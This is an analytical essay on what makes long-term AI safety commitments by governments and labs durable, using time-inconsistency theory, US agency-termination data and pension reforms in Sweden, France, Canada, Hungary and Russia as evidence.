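# Which governing structures can sustain long-term AI safety commitments

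## Why long-term promises are hard to keep

An AI safety commitment is a rule or promise by a government or company to limit the dangers of artificial intelligence, even when it would rather not. For example, a parliament may require developers to test powerful systems before release, or a company may publish a list of dangers it will check for and promise to hold back any model that shows them. Keeping such a promise means delay, extra staff and lost sales now. The benefit is avoiding an accident that might have happened years later, perhaps to people who will never know they were spared. Pensions, flood defences and climate policy also require sacrifices now for benefits later. Governments have struggled with them for much longer, so most of the evidence on what makes such promises last comes from those fields.

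A commitment, in general, is a stated rule or promise that someone makes in order to bind their own later choices, or those of their successors. Its durability is how long it stays in force and keeps changing what people do. Both halves of that definition matter, because a commitment can fail in two ways. Repeal is the formal ending: a legislature strikes the testing law from the books. Erosion is the weakening of a commitment that formally remains, through delay, lost funding, new wording or non-enforcement: the testing law stands, but the inspectors have no budget. Repeal usually has a date and often a vote. Erosion may have neither, which makes it harder to notice and much harder to count. (Durability is also not the same as merit. Some rules deserve to go.)

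A state can make an AI safety commitment through a statute, a regulation, an executive order, a treaty or the mandate of a public agency. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, usually make their promises in a safety framework, a published policy stating which dangers the lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A lab may also write commitments into its charter or ownership structure. A state's rules mostly restrain others, though the state can rewrite them, whereas a lab's framework restrains the lab itself. Unless an outsider has a say, the lab also judges whether it has kept its promises.

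### A good plan that stops looking good

Suppose a safety test costs 10 on the day it is run and prevents a loss of 15 a year later. The person in charge counts present costs and benefits in full but multiplies all future ones by 0.6, whether they are one year away or ten. Years before the test, both the cost and the benefit are in the future, so the test is worth 0.6 × 15 − 0.6 × 10 = 9 − 6 = +3, and the person promises to run it. On the day of the test, the benefit still counts as 9, but the cost now counts as the full 10. The test is now worth −1, so the person skips it, even though they meant the promise and no one has learned anything new about the danger.

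This reversal is an example of time inconsistency, in which a plan that looks best in advance stops looking best to the same decision-maker when the time comes to act. The special weight on the present causes it, rather than plain impatience. Someone who discounted steadily, multiplying future values by 0.6 for *each* year of delay, would never have made the promise, because they would value the test at 0.36 × 15 − 0.6 × 10 = −0.6 a year ahead and at −1 on the day.

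The example also shows roughly what a remedy has to do. Any penalty greater than 1 is enough to get the test run, as long as it falls on the day itself. Suppose the cost of the test rises to 14 because a rival is about to release its own model and a month's delay will lose customers. From years ahead, the test is still barely worth running (+0.6). On the day, it is worth −5, so the penalty now has to be greater than 5. Competition can therefore make a promise much harder to keep even when the promise is still worth making.

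In the classic paper on this problem, *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) imagined policymakers who weigh the whole future correctly, with no bias toward the present, and whose goals never change. They showed that such policymakers still do badly if they choose whatever is best at each moment, because other people act today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow. The paper was one of two joint articles for which they received the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

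Their plainest example is a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once houses are there, it makes sense to protect them with dams and levees, even though these are expensive. A government can announce that it will build no levees, and people who believe it will live elsewhere. But those who think it through will see that the government will protect them once enough of them have moved in, so they build houses and the government then builds levees. The government's decision is sensible at each step. Patents present the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it, but if inventors expect that, there will be fewer inventions.

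Kydland and Prescott formalize this with a two-period model. Welfare, *S*, depends on the government's policies in each period, π₁ and π₂, and on what people do in each, *x*₁ and *x*₂. People choose *x*₁ based partly on what they expect π₂ to be. A government planning in advance therefore considers both the direct effects of π₂ and how the expectation of it changes *x*₁. By the second period, *x*₁ is already fixed, so a government choosing afresh ignores the effect of that expectation. Its choice matches the original plan only if π₂ has no influence on *x*₁, or if *x*₁ doesn't affect welfare, either directly or through *x*₂. Otherwise *S* is lower than it could have been.

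The economist Nancy Stokey pointed out how surprising this was. Anyone can see why a greedy despot, or a society of quarrelling interests, gets bad policy; but as Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, noted, Kydland and Prescott had found the trouble in a society of identical households. (Their application of the argument to inflation became a standard case for independent central banks.)

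It is easy to construct an AI version of the flood plain example. A government announces that no model may go on sale until it passes a safety test. A lab expects the government to relent once billions have been spent on a finished model and jobs depend on it, so it builds the model first and asks for a waiver afterwards. Fining the official who grants the waiver would help, but only if the lab knows about the fine and believes it will be imposed before it starts spending. For the skipped test in the numerical example, a penalty that applies when the test is due is enough, whatever anyone believed beforehand.

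So far, the decision-maker has been someone who at least once wanted to keep the promise. Often someone else has to keep it, because ministers lose elections, chief executives leave, and new investors take seats on boards. Boston (2014) observed in *Governing for the Future* that even the most far-sighted leaders cannot bind their successors to govern well for the long term. Turnover is a separate cause of broken promises, and in one respect it is harder to overcome. A successor who puts the loss at 5 instead of 15 will think the test a waste however far away it is, and reminding them of the original reasoning won't help, since they never accepted it. A successor who disagrees can still be constrained by a vote they cannot win, a contract, a court, or a group of beneficiaries they are afraid to anger.

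### Three hurdles before the promise exists

Governments have to adopt a commitment before it can last. The best-known account of when elected governments do so is *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), by the political scientist Alan Jacobs. Jacobs studied about a century of pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States, focusing on investments, meaning policies that imposed a short-term cost on society for a larger benefit later. He argues that such policies must meet three conditions to be adopted.

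The obstacle people usually think of is electoral risk. Voters have limited attention, and they notice a tax rise this year more readily than a solvent pension fund in thirty years. A government with a safe majority can risk the tax rise, unlike one that expects to lose narrowly. The second obstacle is the difficulty of prediction. Long-term policies work through long, complex chains of causes, and politicians will not accept sacrifices now for a benefit they doubt will arrive. Boston restates this argument and adds that part of the doubt is political, because leaders want to know that later politicians will find it hard to raid or misuse what they have built. The last obstacle is institutional capacity, which concerns organised interests such as employers, unions and industry associations. These groups look far ahead, but they would rather shift a long-term problem onto somebody else than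 pay to solve it.

Jacobs (2008), in *The Politics of When*, found a counterintuitive result of that third hurdle when comparing pension reforms in Britain and the United States. Margaret Thatcher's government had a large, disciplined majority in one of the world's most centralised democracies. American authority over pensions was divided among the president, two chambers of Congress and their committees, all of them potential veto players (people or bodies whose agreement is needed to change a policy). Yet the Americans accepted losses early, although many veto players are usually expected to make painful reform less likely. Their 1977 reform was the largest single peacetime tax increase in US history up to then, costing over 0.4% of GDP a year in its first four years. Their 1983 reform imposed tax increases and benefit cuts worth more than half a point of GDP through 1989. The British reform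 of 1986 fell mostly on future pensioners, and its cuts to the earnings-related state pension took full effect only in 2010. Its one real investment, a voluntary private pension, was expected to cost about £1 billion over five years and to save contributors 0.1 percentage points of payroll tax forty years later.

Jacobs argues that this happened because the American system made it hard for any one group to shift the burden onto another, so groups that cared about the long run had reason to accept an investment. The argument rests on a handful of cases, and the American outcome also shows how hard it is to predict long-term results. The 1983 reform was expected to keep the programme solvent until 2060, but that forecast proved far too optimistic.

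Research on climate policy offers some support. In *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking*, Finnegan (2022) compared high-income democracies and found that two institutions helped. Proportional electoral rules made politicians less vulnerable to electoral defeat, and regular bargaining between industry and the state let governments compensate the losers. Each worked better when the other was present. Democracies therefore differ in how short-sighted they are, which is also the premise of Jacobs's review, *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies* (2016).

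All of this concerns how policies get adopted, and the conditions that get a policy adopted need not be the ones that keep it in place. A government may pass a costly law because it is unusually safe from electoral defeat, and a successor with a thin majority then has to bear the costs. Of the three hurdles, prediction looks the worst for AI. An actuary can at least count the people who will turn 65 in 2050, but nobody has comparable figures for the harms of AI systems that do not exist yet. A government without competitive elections has less to fear from voters, but it still has to predict those harms and satisfy powerful interests.

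### How long commitments survive

If a commitment faces the same chance *p* of repeal every year, its chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*t*</sup>. At a yearly risk of 5%, 60% of commitments survive ten years, 36% survive twenty, and half are repealed in less than fourteen. A 90% chance of lasting twenty years requires a yearly risk of about half a percent. If commitments also face an independent 5% yearly risk of serious erosion, only 36% are intact after ten years.

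*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) used the US government's manual, which lists abolished agencies, to follow every agency created between 1946 and 1997, except advisory, multilateral and educational or research bodies. Of these 426 agencies, 251 (59%) had ended by the close of 1997. Lewis prints the share as 62%, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59%. The conventional view had long been that government bodies almost never die, and in 1976 Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 American agencies had ended. Lewis pointed out that Kaufman's sample consisted largely of survivors, because it left out agencies created after 1923 that had ended before 1973.

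The data cover 6,550 agency-years (one agency existing for one calendar year), so 251 endings work out to about 3.8% a year. This crude average suggests the 5% yardstick is roughly right, though slightly pessimistic.

Lewis estimated what raised or lowered the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. The model compared agencies under different political conditions while allowing for unemployment, war, the agency's size and whether its founders meant it to be temporary. Having a president from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation raised the hazard by about 67%. Having one party in control of both Congress and the White House roughly doubled it. The hazard rose most, more than tripling, when one party had controlled both at the agency's creation and the other party controlled both now. Agencies in that position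 were about 20% less likely to survive ten years. Turnover endangers agencies mainly by giving power to people who never wanted them.

Legal form also mattered. Agencies based on a statute were about half as likely to end as those based on an executive decision, since a president can undo an executive decision without asking Congress. Because the risk accumulates, cutting it from 5% to 2.5% a year raises the chance of surviving twenty years from 36% to 60%.

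This evidence is about organisations, and how far it applies to promises depends on what counts as an ending. Lewis counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions all changed, even when some of its work carried on, but not if it only changed its name or moved whole into a larger agency. In 1995, for example, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission but handed its remaining functions to a new board in the Department of Transportation. The 59% figure therefore overstates how often the government stopped doing something. But an agency that lost half its staff and all its influence would still count as alive.

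*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) catches more of that second kind of failure, because it tracks changes to federal programmes' funding as well as their restructuring and termination. The data covered all 2,059 programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Cuts, alterations and eliminations were all common, and Congress was most likely to impose them when its partisan make-up differed substantially from that of the Congress that had enacted the programme. Terminations jumped in the first year of Ronald Reagan's presidency. Two studies with different units and measures of failure thus point to partisan change as the cause, though both cover a single country where two parties alternate in power.

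The yardstick also assumes that the risk is the same every year, which is probably wrong. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, built a model in which politicians abolish an agency only after watching it for a while, since abolition is costly and hard to reverse. If that is right, risk does not simply fall with age, as an old saying in the study of bureaucracy holds, and a quiet first few years are weaker evidence of a commitment's strength than one would like. Wars also matter: in Lewis's data, they made agencies about two and a half times as likely to end. A commitment with a low average risk can therefore still be very fragile in a year of upheaval.

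### How long an AI safety commitment must last

An AI safety commitment has no natural end date, unlike a pension promise, which has to last as long as the pensioners live. The best available substitute is a forecast of when the most dangerous systems will arrive, and forecasters disagree about that by more than a decade.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is at the short end of the range of forecasts. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI able to replace a company's entire staff of human researchers will likely arrive in 2027. It gave a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast, expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).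 Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is at the long end, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. But even Erdil, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), gave a 10–20% chance that AI improving AI would set off an explosive advance within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put that chance above 50%.

These estimates change quickly. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Kokotajlo still gave only even odds that AI would replace the human researchers before 2029. By November all the update's forecasters thought 2027 likely, mostly because of an outside estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Forecasts that shift by a year or more within a few months are a poor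 basis for a commitment with a fixed expiry date. The November forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if developers kept a commitment to slow down, the forecast date would move later.

The forecast dates mark when a commitment has to be working, and the need for it presumably continues afterwards, when the systems are in use and more capable ones are on the way. A commitment therefore has to last at least one to fourteen years or so, depending on the forecast. At a 5% annual risk of repeal, a law in force today has a 49% chance of reaching 2040, and it would have to get through three American presidential elections before that year begins. If the short forecasts are right, the same law has a 95% chance of surviving the next year, so ordinary repeal is a minor concern. It matters more whether such a law is already in force, and whether officials and labs keep applying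 it during the few months when a delay would hurt them most.

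## Pension reform in Sweden and France

Pension reforms are a good test of commitments because they usually schedule their costs years in advance, which makes it easy to check whether politicians follow through. Sweden and France are both rich democracies with ageing populations and powerful pensioner votes. In the 1990s, Sweden adopted a formula that can cut pensions already being paid, and has kept it through changes of government in 2006, 2014 and 2022. France adopted an increase in its pension age in 2023, but its parliament halted the increase less than three years later.

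### How Sweden reached agreement

Sweden's old pension scheme could cover its costs only if the economy grew by 3–4% a year with full employment, and by the 1980s it was clear that this would not happen. The 1991 election brought in a four-party centre-right minority coalition, which faced a severe economic crisis. The Social Democrats were still by far the largest party, and a reform they opposed might not outlast their return to office. The coalition therefore gave them seats on the working group that would design the new system, as Weaver (2011) describes in *The politics of automatic stabilization mechanisms in public pension programs*. Two smaller parties got no seats, and neither did the unions or employers, which the negotiators believed made agreement easier.

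The Swedish parliament, the Riksdag, approved the principles in 1994. The Social Democrats won power that autumn and kept the working group. Most of the detailed legislation passed in 1998. The group continues as the Pension Group, where the parties to the agreement settle changes before they reach parliament. It began with five parties and now includes all eight in the Riksdag.

Sweden's system uses notional accounts. Workers are credited with 16% of their earnings, but the account is only a record, because the money pays today's pensioners. Another 2.5% of earnings goes into real investments. The recorded balance grows each year in line with average earnings. When someone retires, the pensions agency converts the balance into a yearly pension using the life expectancy of people born in the same year, so a generation that lives longer has to work longer for the same yearly amount. The pension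 then rises each year by the growth in average earnings minus 1.6 percentage points, because the starting pension already includes an advance on that much growth.

These links keep costs and income roughly in step, but the two can still diverge. If the workforce shrinks while average pay keeps rising, for example, the accounts grow faster than the contributions that fund them. Because the contribution rate is fixed, any correction has to be made through benefits. A few years after the main reform, the Riksdag added the balancing rule to make that correction. It is an automatic rule, a formula that adjusts a policy without a new political decision.

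### The balancing rule, step by step

The rule starts from one number, which the agency calculates every year:

Balance ratio = (buffer funds + contribution assets) ÷ pension liabilities

The buffer funds are real investments, built up from past surpluses. Contribution assets are an estimate of the value of future contributions. The agency calculates them by multiplying a year's contributions by the average time between paying a krona in and getting it back as a pension, which is around 30 years. Liabilities are the balances in all workers' accounts plus the payments current pensioners can expect over the rest of their lives.

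Suppose contributions are 3 a year. The contribution assets are then 3 × 30 = 90, and buffer funds of 8 bring the total to 98. If liabilities are 100, the balance ratio is 0.98. A ratio below 1 triggers the rule, which in its original form multiplied the normal adjustment by the ratio. A pension due to rise by 3% would therefore be multiplied by 1.03 × 0.98 = 1.0094, a rise of about 0.9%. Workers' accounts would also be 2% lower than under the normal adjustment. Once the ratio is above 1 again, pensions and accounts grow faster than usual until they reach the level they would have had without the reduction.

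Pensioners don't get back the income they lose in lean years, even when their pensions later catch up. *Improving Sweden's Automatic Pension Adjustment Mechanism* (Barr and Diamond, 2011) gives the example of a pension of 100 that goes through two lean years and two catch-up years. It ends at 114.3, the same as it would have without the adjustment, but the pensioner has received 4 less in total. Barr and Diamond thought this put too much of the risk on retired people, who have less chance than workers to make up a loss.

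The calculation uses only historical figures. Settergren, head of analysis at the Swedish Pensions Agency, explains why in *Reasons, design and performance of the Swedish automatic balance mechanism* (2019). The designers considered a more intelligent, forward-looking rule that would need human judgement, but they expected either the rule or the people applying it to give way once the judgement was that pensions had to fall. They accepted less stable pensions in exchange for a number that nobody could change by arguing.

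### The test of 2008

In 2008 the buffer funds lost 21% of their value, and the balance ratio fell to 0.9672. Because the balancing rule works with a delay, the cut was due in January 2010, eight months before a general election. Weak wage growth was already going to reduce pensions by 1.3%, and the rule would have brought the total cut to 4.6%, after a 4.5% rise the year before (Sundén 2009, *The Swedish Pension System and the Economic Crisis*).

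A former Social Democratic finance minister proposed putting 200 billion kronor of general tax revenue into the system to stop the brake, as Swedes call the rule, from taking effect. The Pension Group refused and instead changed the formula to value the buffer funds at their three-year average, which raised the ratio to 0.9826 and reduced the 2010 cut to 3.0%. The agency running the system objected to this method, and others warned that it would make the ratio a less accurate measure of the system's finances. The Riksdag passed the change anyway in October 2009. The change postponed much of the reduction, raising the projected cut for 2011 from 1.7% to 2.8%.

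Swedish pensions fell by about 3% in 2010, a little over 4% in 2011 and just under 3% in 2014, going by the index figures in *Last lessons learned from the Swedish public pension system*, by Boado-Penas, Naka and Settergren. But the government also cut taxes on pensions, which the paper says roughly offset retired people's losses. The pension system therefore balanced its books at the expense of the general budget, which the reform was supposed to protect, and this seriously qualifies Sweden's success. Settergren, who helped run the system through these years, says it is "largely unknown" whether voters and legislators accept the rule.

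Weaver had expected roughly this kind of trouble. Automatic rules appeal to politicians because cuts can happen without a vote, but politicians can still win credit by stopping the cuts when they arrive. Weaver therefore argued that such rules are prone to erosion, particularly when the losses are large and an election is close. Outright reversal is most likely when a party that never supported the rule takes office. Both happened in Germany. In 1997 Helmut Kohl's government passed a formula linking pensions to life expectancy without the support of the Social Democrats, who abolished it after winning the 1998 election. They introduced a similar formula under another name in 2004. In 2008, with an election due the next year, a coalition of the two largest parties suspended part of the pension calculation for two years, so pensions rose by 1.1% instead of 0.46%.

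Yet Weaver judged that the Swedish rule had done well in its first test, because the parties had softened it without putting new money into the pension system or abandoning the principle. The later pension cuts support that view, although the tax cuts count against it. On balance, the rule seems to have kept the pension system solvent but did not make pensioners bear much of the cost.

### Softer brakes and a new accelerator

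The Pension Group agreed in 2014 to soften the rule again. The rule now closes only a third of the gap in any one year. In the example above, the ratio of 0.98 is treated as 0.9933, and the 3% rise falls to 2.3% instead of 0.9%. A shortfall takes longer to clear, but lower benefits still cover it in the end. The agency had also proposed waiting to apply the rule until the ratio had been below 1 for three years in a row, but the politicians rejected this.

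Pensions had caught up by 2018, and the problem since then has been what to do with a surplus. The balance ratio rose from 1.0347 for 2019 to 1.1695 for 2026. The Swedish Pensions Agency, Pensionsmyndigheten (2026), attributes the increase to higher retirement ages, growth in the buffer funds and more contributors.

In August 2025 the Pension Group agreed to distribute some of this money. The government's bill, *Utdelning av överskott i inkomstpensionssystemet* (2026), provides for a payout of a third of any excess above a ratio of 1.15, so a ratio of 1.18 would add 1% to pensions and to workers' accounts. The government argues that a system whose wealth keeps growing without anyone benefiting could lose political support. Several expert bodies, including Sweden's Fiscal Policy Council, replied that the government had not studied the idea enough. Jönköping University pointed out that the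 brake includes a way of restoring pensions afterwards, while a payout is permanent. Three of the buffer funds wanted a cap on payouts and a minimum level of reserves, and the government promised to analyse both later.

The social insurance committee (2026) recorded in its May report that no member of the Riksdag filed a motion against the bill. The new rule came into force on 1 August 2026. It has led to no payout so far, and Habbe reported in October in *Pensionen höjs 2027* (2026) that there would be none for 2027. According to Habbe's *Sveriges pensionärer kan få 840 miljoner extra* (2026), the agency now expects a payout of 0.2% in 2028, worth about 840 million kronor, of which pensioners would keep 440 million after tax and reduced benefits.

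The major changes have all favoured the people drawing pensions at the time: smoothing in 2009, tax cuts in the years of negative adjustment, slower braking after 2014 and, in 2026, a rule for paying out future surpluses. None was reckless, and a ratio of 1.15 is a large buffer. But when all the parties belong to the agreement, nobody in parliament has a reason to object if they loosen the rules together.

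### France's rise to 64, and its suspension

France raised its minimum pension age from 60 to 62 in 2010. In January 2023 Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne proposed raising it to 64, in steps of three months for each birth year. The age of 64 would first apply to people born in 1968. Newly eligible workers would also need 43 years of contributions for a full pension starting in 2027, rather than 2035. The government expected gross savings of nearly €18 billion a year by 2030.

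All eight main union organisations opposed the plan, and on several days more than a million people marched against it, even by the interior ministry's count. President Emmanuel Macron's allies had lost their majority in the National Assembly the year before, so they needed opposition votes, which they never secured. Borne put the reform into a social security budget bill, which limits the time for debate, and the Assembly ran out of time in February before voting on the whole bill. The Senate approved the final text on 16 March by 193 votes to 114. That afternoon Borne invoked Article 49.3 of the constitution, under which a bill passes without a vote unless the Assembly brings down the government. On 20 March a motion of no confidence won 278 votes, nine short of the 287 it needed. The Constitutional Council upheld the higher pension age on 14 April, and it began to take effect in September.

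For two years the schedule ran as planned, and people born in 1963 had to wait until age 62 and nine months to retire. Macron called an early election in 2024 that left the Assembly split into three blocs, none close to a majority, and the Assembly then voted out two prime ministers in ten months. A third, Sébastien Lecornu, needed the Socialists to spare his government. On 14 October 2025 he offered to suspend the reform, and two days later a motion of no confidence failed by 18 votes.

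The Assembly approved the suspension on 12 November 2025 by 255 votes to 146. The Senate, where the right has a majority, removed it from the 2026 social security budget bill, but the Assembly restored it and passed the bill in a final vote on 16 December by 247 to 232. The Assembly never held a final vote on the reform itself.

The new law holds the pension age at 62 years and nine months until January 2028. People born in 1964 or the first three months of 1965 can retire at that age, and those born in 1964 need 170 quarters of contributions, one fewer than before. The age then starts rising again, but most people born between 1964 and 1968 can retire three months earlier than under the 2023 law. The pension age reaches 64 for those born from 1969. Lecornu said 3.5 million people would eventually benefit. He first put the cost at €400 million in 2026 and €1.8 billion in 2027. After the government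 widened the measure to cover more people who had started work young, it estimated the cost at €300 million in 2026 and €1.9 billion in 2027.

The suspension is formally erosion by delay, because the age of 64 remains in the law. But a presidential election is due in spring 2027, several months before the age starts rising again, so every candidate can promise to stop the increase permanently.

### Canada's rule for changing the rules

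Canada protected its reform differently. The Canada Pension Plan covers workers everywhere except Quebec, which runs a parallel scheme. The federal government cannot make major changes to the plan without the consent of at least two-thirds of the provinces, containing at least two-thirds of the population. Weaver found that this requirement delayed reform for years. Federal politicians saw little point in proposing unpopular measures that the provinces would probably block and some provincial ministers would certainly denounce.

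In 1995 the Canada Pension Plan's chief actuary estimated that its fund would run out by 2015 and that contributions would then have to reach 14.2% of earnings by 2030. In response, the federal government and eight of the ten provinces agreed in 1997 to raise the rate from 5.85% to 9.9% over six years. They also trimmed benefits through technical changes that few people could understand, which provided just over a quarter of the improvement in the plan's finances.

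The Canadian agreement set a default that applies if the chief actuary finds the plan unsustainable over the long term and ministers cannot agree on a remedy. Contributions then rise to cover half the shortfall, and pensions stop rising with prices for three years. Swedish law puts the whole adjustment on benefits, whereas the Canadian default divides it between workers and pensioners. Sharing the adjustment gives each side a reason to bargain, much as Jacobs found in American pension politics. The default is weakened by the federal cabinet's power to override it by order.

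The default had never come into effect when Weaver wrote in 2011, so the Canadian case offers little evidence of how politicians behave when an automatic cut is imminent. It does suggest that they may apply pressure earlier, to the actuary's assumptions. Shortly before the first report under the new law, the government dismissed the chief actuary, Bernard Dussault. Dussault said that finance ministry officials had pressed him to change his assumptions after a preliminary estimate showed that contributions needed to rise by 0.1% of payroll. The government denied any connection. The consultant who finished the report found a surplus of 0.1%. Sweden's reliance on past data leaves less room for such a dispute, though politicians can still change the formula openly, as they did in 2009.

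### Agreement, formula or money?

Fiscal pressure better explains why governments adopt these reforms than why they keep them. Sweden adopted its reform during an economic crisis, and Canada did so as its pension fund was running down. But France suspended its reform while running one of the largest deficits in the euro area, just after a previous prime minister had lost office over a plan to reduce that deficit. Good finances since 2018 have probably helped Sweden keep its reform, because few people oppose a rule that imposes no losses.

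Under Sweden's formula, a pension cut takes effect unless opponents assemble a majority to stop it. The French law was also automatic, raising the pension age by three months for each birth year unless new legislation stopped it. Kohl's formula in Germany worked the same way, and it did not survive the next election. Automatic rules make a reform harder to reverse, but opponents in France and Germany were still able to reverse theirs.

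The breadth of the original agreement is the explanation that best fits the two cases. In Sweden, every party likely to lead a government had agreed to the cuts before they took effect, so none could blame a rival for them. Sweden has even raised its retirement ages, the kind of measure that set off protests in France. As of 2019, Settergren reports, parliament had recently decided to raise the earliest pension age from 61 to 63 and to link it to life expectancy from 2026. France's reform had no such cross-party agreement to protect it once its supporters lost control of the Assembly. This matches the American evidence that agencies and programmes are most at risk when power passes to people who opposed them, although the French president who had wanted the reform was still in office.

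France's 2010 increase in the retirement age to 62 is an exception. It also passed against united unions and the Socialist opposition, but when the Socialists won the presidency and a majority in 2012, they kept the general age at 62. They restored retirement at 60 only for some people who had started work young, and later lengthened the contribution period. A reform with narrow support can therefore last if its opponents, once in government, need the money and prefer to let their predecessors take the blame. In 2025, by contrast, the Socialists could demand the suspension in return for keeping Lecornu in office, without having to write the budget that paid for it.

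Another weakness of the comparison is that the parties chose what to agree on. Sweden's reform was complicated, slow to take effect and generous to people close to retirement, so it was easier to support than a higher pension age, which everyone could understand. The reform may have lasted partly because of this design and partly because of the agreement it made possible, but four countries are too few to separate the two effects.

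## Retirement ages in Hungary, Russia and China

France's government had to suspend its pension reform because its supporters no longer controlled parliament. A ruler who faces no real elections should be able to avoid that problem, and some people believe autocracies can therefore impose a painful reform, sit out the protests and wait decades for the benefit. Retirement ages are a good way to test this because raising them is unpopular almost everywhere and the savings build up slowly. Hungary decided to raise its retirement age in the 1990s, Russia in 2018 and China in 2024. Hungary was by far the most democratic of the three when it acted.

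### Why an autocrat might plan ahead

The classic account of an autocrat's interest in the future is *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, by the economist Mancur Olson (1993). It asks why people in 1920s China preferred a warlord who taxed them continuously to bandits who robbed them and left. A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind. A "stationary bandit", who holds a territory and taxes it every year, does better if his subjects keep enough to make work and investment worthwhile. If he collects a third of any increase in national income, he recovers what he spends on public order or roads as long as each extra unit of spending raises that income by at least three units.

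This only works if the ruler expects to stay in power. A ruler who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year. One who feels secure, or who wants to leave the country to an heir, has reason to plan much further ahead. He should be willing to raise the retirement age, because he expects to still be in power when the savings arrive.

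Olson still thought autocrats were bad at making believable promises. No court can overrule an absolute ruler, so he can break his word whenever his position becomes insecure. Every succession is also uncertain, because the country can't have an independent body strong enough to install his successor when that body would also be strong enough to remove him. Olson admitted that elected leaders may have even shorter horizons than autocrats. But in a secure democracy, courts keep enforcing contracts after the leaders have gone, and he could find no long line of absolute rulers who had respected their subjects' property without interruption.

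Fear of unrest also discourages even secure autocrats from long-term reform. Suppose staying in power is worth 100 to a ruler, and raising the retirement age would increase that to 104. If announcing the reform creates a 3% risk of overthrow, it is just worthwhile, because its expected value is 0.97 × 104, or about 100.9. At a 5% risk, the expected value falls to 98.8, so he leaves the retirement age unchanged. Expecting a longer reign need not change his decision, because if it doubles both the value of office and the savings from reform, the most risk he will accept is still just under 4%.

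Cutting pensions may be especially dangerous for an autocrat. In *The Autocratic Welfare State*, Knutsen and Rasmussen (2017) examined 140 countries with data going back to the 1880s and found that autocracies were as likely as democracies to have old-age pensions, though theirs covered fewer people. Having a pension programme made an autocracy less likely to collapse. Knutsen and Rasmussen argue that pensions make a regime's promises to its key supporters more credible, a more optimistic view of autocratic commitments than Olson's. If they are right, a ruler who takes pensions away weakens one of the things that keep him in power.

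### Hungary went first

Prisiazhniuk and Sokhey (2023), in *Cracking the Nest Egg*, compared Hungary and Russia because both had a communist past, a shrinking and ageing population, and a pension system they struggled to afford. The aim is to hold most things constant, so that the main remaining difference, the type of regime, can explain why the outcomes differed.

Hungary first legislated for a higher retirement age in 1993, paused the increase, and returned to it in 1995 under a Socialist government. Parliament passed the new law in autumn 1996, about two years before the next election. Only the trade unions organised against it, and they won a slower phase-in, especially for women. The finance minister resigned in early 1996, but his complaint was that the government's spending cuts were too small. Prisiazhniuk and Sokhey attribute the limited opposition to a broad consensus in favour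 of market reforms and to the public's low opinion of the existing pension system. By 2022 the retirement age had risen by ten years for women and five for men.

Russia received the same advice throughout the 1990s, but President Boris Yeltsin never had a majority in parliament and never seriously proposed an increase. His successor, Vladimir Putin, had more power, but in January 2005 cuts to pensioners' benefits set off the largest protests over a social issue since the fall of communism, with pensioners shouting "Down with Putin!" For 18 years, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Reversing Pension Policy in Russia…Again* (2018), Putin either avoided the question of the retirement age or promised not to raise it.

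Vladimir Putin won his fourth presidential election in March 2018. His prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, announced a plan to raise the retirement age only after the election, while Russia was hosting the football World Cup. The age would rise from 60 to 65 for men and from 55 to 63 for women. In one survey, 80% of Russians opposed the change and 6% supported it. Many feared they would not live to collect a pension, with good reason in regions where the average man dies before 65. Trust in Putin fell from 52.4% in November 2017 to 36.8% in September 2018.

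Putin then defended the reform on television and offered concessions, including a new retirement age of 60 for women instead of 63. *When the Dictator Steps In* (Kruk 2024) used Russian polling data and found that the speech did not restore his approval rating. The government went ahead with the rest of the increase. Putin could therefore override public opinion, but he had waited until after an election to do so, much as the Hungarian Socialists had tried to keep their reform well away from the next one. A government can worry about an election even when it isn't fair, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute pointed out that Russia's rulers care about how much they have to cheat.

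### Private accounts, adopted and abandoned

The second half of the comparison concerns pension privatisation, which diverts part of workers' compulsory contributions into individual, privately managed accounts. Hungary introduced it in 1998, and Russia passed its law in December 2001. In Russia the accounts received 6 percentage points of a 22% contribution. Money diverted to the accounts could no longer go to current pensioners, so the state had to make up the shortfall. One set of estimates put the cost to Hungary at 1.4–2.2% of GDP a year for 43 years. The reform was a long-term investment of the kind Jacobs studied.

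Hungary and Russia both retreated from the reform. In December 2010, after the financial crisis, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, used its new supermajority to reverse it in less than a month, without a legislative debate. Savers had a few weeks to decide whether to switch back to the state system. The reversal gained the government an estimated $14.2 billion in the short term. Russia began its retreat in 2012 and permanently stopped contributions to the accounts in 2014. The decision took years because officials responsible for social policy wanted to end the accounts, while the economic ministries and the pension funds defended them. Russians can keep the savings they already had but cannot add to them. Because the Russian system still formally exists, this is a case of erosion, whereas Hungary's reversal was close to outright repeal.

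Prisiazhniuk and Sokhey conclude that democracies can be more flexible than autocracies. Leaders learn from competitive elections what the public will accept, and a party that guesses wrong can try again at the next election. An autocrat knows less about public opinion and might lose power permanently after a wrong guess. Rival officials can also stall a decision even when voters aren't involved.

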